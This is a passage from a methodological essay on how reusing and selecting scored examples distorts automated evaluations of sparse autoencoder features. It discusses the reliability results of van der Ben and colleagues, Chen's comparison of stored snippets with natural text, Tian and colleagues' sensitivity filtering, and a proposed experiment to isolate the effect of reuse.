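A more severe cut on the same noisy scores, without added runs, increases the error. In the earlier pool of features with a reliability of 0.5, the old scores of the top tenth were 0.088 too high on average. Those of the top hundredth were 0.133 too high, because a more extreme score usually needed more luck. The SkillsBench results fit this pattern. The rule that picked 23 per cent of cells exaggerated their loss by about 16 points, and the rule that picked 10 per cent exaggerated it by 46. But the rules differed in more than severity. Picking cells for a high score without the skill selects only for good luck in that score, whereas picking them for a loss also selects for bad luck in the score with the skill.

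The distortion also depends on which system the researcher grades. If she reports the old runs of the system whose results were used to pick the items, the whole error remains, as it did for the policies that withheld skills. If she reruns that system, luck in the old runs no longer affects its score, but the system is still at a disadvantage, as A was against B on the items A had failed.

All these factors apply to the scorer's eight mistakes on the "stop" feature. The researcher picked each one based on a single verdict, kept only a fifth of the 40 snippets, and might well grade the same scorer on them again. If its verdicts are as noisy as the answers Wang measured, a scorer with 80 per cent accuracy would get about three of the eight right on a second attempt.

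## Whether the distortion changes which feature or method looks best

If reuse adds five points to every feature's score, the scores are wrong but the best feature still comes first. The order changes only when the error differs between features or methods. Suppose method A is better than method B by a lead L, and reuse inflates their scores by b(A) and b(B). Noise aside, B overtakes A when

b(B) − b(A) > L

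Years of tuning on ImageNet and SQuAD barely changed the ranking of models, but a test set built from one model's failures put an equally good model ahead of it. Features are harder to rank than models because researchers often score each feature on only a few texts, so the ranking can change depending on which texts they happen to choose.

### Five draws of ten texts

van der Ben and colleagues measured this luck on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about 50 times larger. For each feature they took the 100 text sequences that activated it most strongly and drew ten at random. Gemini Flash wrote a description from the ten and then scored it. They did this five times per feature, with a new sample and a new description each time, for 239 features of Pythia and 159 of Apertus.

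They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth test called purity. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the texts with the highest ratings also activate the feature most.

They estimated reliability from how well a feature's five scores agreed. This estimate can fall slightly below zero, even though reliability is a share of variance and can't truly be negative. They also measured how much the highest-scoring features overlapped between each pair of draws, and divided that by the overlap expected between two random selections.

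| Test | Reliability, Pythia / Apertus | Overlap of top 10, as a multiple of chance | Overlap of top 20, as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.82 / 0.97 | 1.43 / 0.85 |
| Detection | 0.18 / 0.07 | 2.09 / 0.99 | 1.76 / 1.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 / 0.16 | 6.19 / 4.52 | 3.80 / 2.68 |
| Purity | −0.01 / −0.08 | 1.68 / 2.22 | 1.35 / 1.29 |

Two random top tens from 239 features share 0.4 features on average, so an overlap of twice chance is still less than one shared feature out of ten. Fuzzing had the most overlap, with two or three shared features in each top ten. But fuzzing scores changed a good deal when the researchers reworded the descriptions, while detection scores hardly changed.

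Average detection scores did not reveal how much the ranking changed. On Pythia, the average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 in all five draws while the top ten changed almost completely. Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable in most conditions, but their averages for simulation and purity varied a lot between draws. The average simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. The two models have different features, so the matching pattern probably comes from the sampling procedure. A random seed that picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100 could produce it.

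The reliability estimate counts such shifts as noise, even though a shift that affects all features equally doesn't change their order. When the shifts are removed with a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, simulation's reliability is still very low, at about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The overlap of the top tens, which a common shift can't affect, was no better than chance.

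The simulation test may also have been noisier than OpenAI's original. The paper describes the test as predicting activation token by token, but the published prompt calls for one number per text. A correlation over a few texts is much less stable than one over hundreds of tokens.

### What the best feature's lead is worth

A reliability of 0.18 means that a feature picked for its detection score keeps about a fifth of its lead. In Pythia's first draw, detection scores averaged 0.611 with a standard deviation of 0.053. If they followed a normal distribution, the top ten of 239 would average about 0.72. On the next draw the regression formula predicts

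0.611 + 0.18 × (0.72 − 0.611) ≈ 0.63

which is barely above the average for all features. On Apertus, where the reliability is 0.07, the top ten would fall from 0.70 to 0.61, against an overall average of 0.60.

A case study built on the ten best features of one draw is therefore mostly about features that got lucky in that draw. Sometimes this does little harm. If a researcher steers the model with a chosen feature and the output changes as she predicted, the result stands however she found the feature. It does harm when the old scores are part of the evidence, for example when she writes that an SAE's clearest features concern legal language. Another draw would have given her other features, and perhaps another theme. Besides scoring the chosen features on new texts, she can average over several draws before choosing. If one draw has reliability R, the average of k independent draws has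 a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Five draws would raise detection from 0.18 to 0.52 on Pythia and from 0.07 to 0.28 on Apertus. Reaching 0.8 would take 19 draws on Pythia and 53 on Apertus, which at ten texts per draw would soon use up a pool of 100.

She can't avoid this work by rescoring the texts she already has. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded each description and scored every version on the same texts, simulation had a reliability of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus. On Pythia, the top-ten lists by detection typically had nine features in common. Even when a different language model wrote the descriptions from the same texts, detection had a reliability of 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus. So a colleague who reruns an old evaluation on its original texts may reproduce the ranking almost exactly, even if someone who draws new texts can't reproduce it at all.

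Differences in the descriptions account for less of the instability than differences in the texts. Descriptions from different draws were more alike than descriptions by different explainers, but their scores agreed less. One Pythia feature got nearly the same description in every draw, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Much of that range came from the shift common to all features. In four of the five draws, the feature scored within 0.1 of the draw's average. In the other, it scored 0.46 above the average, and a researcher with only that draw would have taken it for one of the SAE's better features.

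The experiment may itself have reused some examples. The paper says that the scorer worked on held-out sequences, but it describes both the explainer's examples and the active texts in the detection test as a feature's ten strongest. If they were the same ten, each description had an advantage on half of the test.

### The same features on stored and natural text

Chen found a more stable order when comparing 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored snippets and on the new windows of web text. Jev scored the same descriptions on both, but only the stored snippets had the cue of a centred peak.

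The average simulation score fell from 0.478 on the stored snippets to 0.331 on the natural windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. Before the analysis, Chen wrote down a criterion for deciding whether the ranking was harmed. Stored scores had to correlate more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's scores on natural windows, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference had to exclude zero.

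| Rank correlation of stored scores with | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on natural windows | 0.732 | 0.53 to 0.87 |
| The centre rule's scores | 0.512 | 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Difference (centre rule minus natural windows) | −0.221 | −0.52 to 0.06 |

The stored scores correlated more strongly with the natural scores than with the cue, so the test did not show harm. When Chen held the centre rule's score constant, the correlation between stored and natural scores was still 0.710.

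A correlation of 0.732 leaves room for changes that would matter to someone picking features. If the scores are roughly normal, about 77 per cent of all pairs of features keep their order from one set to the other. At the ends of the interval the figure would be 68 and 84 per cent. About six of the ten best features on the stored snippets would be among the ten best on natural text, where chance would give two. Noise explains only part of the reshuffling. Chen compared random halves of each set and estimated how far each could agree with itself, at 0.925 for the stored snippets and 0.888 for the windows. If these are treated as reliabilities, two sets that ranked features identically apart from noise would correlate at

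√(0.925 × 0.888) ≈ 0.91

The rest can't all be attributed to the cue, because the sets also differed in other ways. The stored snippets are shorter, at 17 tokens against 64, and only a fifth of them are inactive, whereas half of the windows were random text. The fall in the average score is ambiguous for the same reason. Jev scored 0.476 on Chen's joined snippets, which average 74 tokens and still carry a position cue. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the mix of active and inactive text might.

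The test also lacked a positive control on real data, a case where the cue was known to have changed the order. Without one, a failure to find harm could mean that there was none or that the test was too weak. Chen tried the decision rule on artificial rankings that mixed the centre rule's scores with the natural-window scores. The decision rule first detected harm when the centre rule had a weight of 0.6, in four of five runs, and detected it in every run from 0.7 upwards. So the test could have missed a cue that supplied half of a ranking.

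### Why both results can be true

van der Ben and colleagues changed the sample of texts and rewrote the description each time, in a pipeline that scored each feature on very few texts. Chen kept the description and changed the kind of text, using sets large enough for their halves to agree. A stored set of 25 snippets has about 425 tokens and a set of ten windows 640, and Jev predicted an activation for each of them. A ranking based on that many predictions can survive a change of text even though a ranking from one small draw is mostly luck.

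The measures also differ. Only the reliability estimates treat a shared shift as noise, so −0.02 and 0.732 can't be compared directly. The fixed description probably helped Chen's rankings agree, but it can't fully explain the agreement. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer and kept the texts, simulation still had a reliability of 0.57 on Pythia and 0.44 on Apertus.

### Which method comes first

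Comparisons of methods average over many features, so luck on any one feature affects them less. They can still be wrong when a test favours one method. Chen's small trained scorer learned from text like the stored snippets. It beat Jev on those snippets by 0.526 to 0.478, but lost on natural windows by 0.193 to 0.331. The comparison is rough because the 0.526 comes from a different group of features, but the reversal is large. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, scored below Jev on both sets, with 0.386 on the snippets and 0.194 on the windows.

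The choice of measure can also change which method scores best on the same texts. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release, Jev beat GPT-4's published predictions by 0.197 to 0.160 on the usual correlation. About three-quarters of this lead came from predicting which texts would activate a neuron more overall, and a quarter from finding the right tokens within a text. On rank correlation, GPT-4 was slightly ahead, by 0.083 to 0.074, though that gap could be chance. Chen could not rule out that Jev had been trained on these data, because its developer has not disclosed its training data and OpenAI's release had been public for three years.

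The evidence is weaker for comparisons between descriptions of the same feature. Chen scored 105 descriptions of the 49 features, with at least two for each. The description that scored best on the stored snippets also scored best on the natural windows for 36 features, compared with about 24 expected by chance. But when the test used half of each set, the best description differed between the stored and natural halves for 29 per cent of features, and between two halves of the same set for 25 or 31 per cent, depending on the set. With so few texts, the effect of changing the source can't be distinguished from noise.

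Comparisons between SAEs have a similar weakness. van der Ben and colleagues scored three SAE designs trained on Pythia: Standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Standard had the highest average on simulation and purity, Matryoshka on detection and BatchTopK on fuzzing. The detection averages differed by only 0.021, and drawing new texts moved a single SAE's average by up to 0.018. The simulation averages differed by 0.154, but drawing new texts moved the average by up to 0.65. A shift that affects two SAEs equally cancels out of the comparison, so researchers should use the same sampling procedure for both and repeat it with several seeds.

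### Moving the cut-off

A selection rule can change which SAE looks best even when the scores have little noise. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably features fire on text that resembles their usual examples in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets that activate it, cut to ten tokens on either side of the activation, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The test doesn't use feature descriptions, so a bad description can't lower the score.

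Tian and colleagues dropped features with fewer than 15 active examples in two million tokens, which were too rare to test. They also dropped any feature that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its shortened snippets, since a low score might then be due to the shortening rather than the feature. In the public GemmaScope collection, these rules removed 51 per cent of features from SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 per cent from those with a million. They acknowledge that the second rule may favour simpler features that need little context.

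The rules could therefore affect the paper's main comparison. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in the smaller GemmaScope SAEs and 0.85 to 0.87 in the largest, but the averages for the largest cover only about a fifth of their features. The true decline is steeper than reported if the discarded features were less sensitive than the rest, and shallower or possibly absent if they were more sensitive.

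The 90 per cent line is also partly a matter of luck. If the check uses all 15 snippets, a feature has to fire on at least 14. One that would fire on 90 per cent of all such snippets passes with a probability of

15 × 0.9¹⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.55

and one that would fire on 80 per cent passes about one time in six. Tian and colleagues reported how many features each rule removed and repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. They also checked that the decline with size remained after they allowed for how often features fire. Other researchers who filter features or examples could do the same at almost no cost, since the scores already exist. If the better SAE at a cut-off of 90 per cent becomes the worse one at 80, the filter has decided the comparison.

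Their scores also show that a high description score does not guarantee a dependable detector. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in an automated test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts. A case study that relied on the description score alone would be wrong about those 82.

### An experiment that would isolate reuse

Neither van der Ben and colleagues nor Chen isolated the effect of reusing scored examples. Changing the draw mixes luck in the texts with changes in the description, and moving from stored snippets to natural windows changes the length, the mix and the position of the peak. An experiment on reuse would need examples that differ only in their history:

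1. Choose 300 features at random. For each one, divide its texts at random into an explaining set and three test sets of 20, with ten active and ten inactive texts in each test set. Call the test sets "reused", "fresh 1" and "fresh 2".
2. Let each method write five descriptions of every feature from the explaining set. Score them on the reused set and keep the best.
3. Score the kept descriptions on all three test sets with new verdicts from the same scorer.
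4. Repeat the procedure with deliberate contamination, by showing one method's explainer the reused texts along with their correct answers.

Detection would suit this design because its texts have no marks that could give away the answers. On the reused set, the difference between the recorded verdicts and the new ones measures how far luck in the recorded verdicts inflated the scores. The difference between the new verdicts on the reused and fresh sets shows how far step 2 favoured descriptions that happened to suit the reused texts.

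To see whether reuse changes the order of two methods, the researcher would calculate

(A − B on reused texts) − (A − B on fresh texts)

With 300 features, each set has 6,000 texts. If the two methods are both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of them, and we treat the texts as independent, this quantity has a standard error of √(2 × 0.15/6,000), or about 0.007. The experiment would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of two percentage points.

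The contaminated run is the positive control that Chen's test lacked. The method that had access to the answers should gain on its rival on the reused texts and gain less, or not at all, on the fresh ones. If the experiment can't detect even that difference, it can't show that ordinary reuse is harmless. Contaminating a tenth of the texts, then half, then all of them would show how small an effect the experiment can detect.

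Ranking features would take far more text. The second fresh set measures how well two clean rankings agree, and the researcher can attribute only disagreement beyond that to reuse. But with 20 texts the reliability is 0.18, so the two clean rankings would correlate at only about 0.18, leaving almost no consistent order for reuse to change. Raising the reliability to 0.8 would take about 380 texts per feature in each test set, half of them active. The three test sets would then need 570 active texts per feature, in addition to those shown to the explainer. Many SAE features don't fire that often in ten million tokens, so the researcher would have to collect much more text or limit her conclusions to common features.
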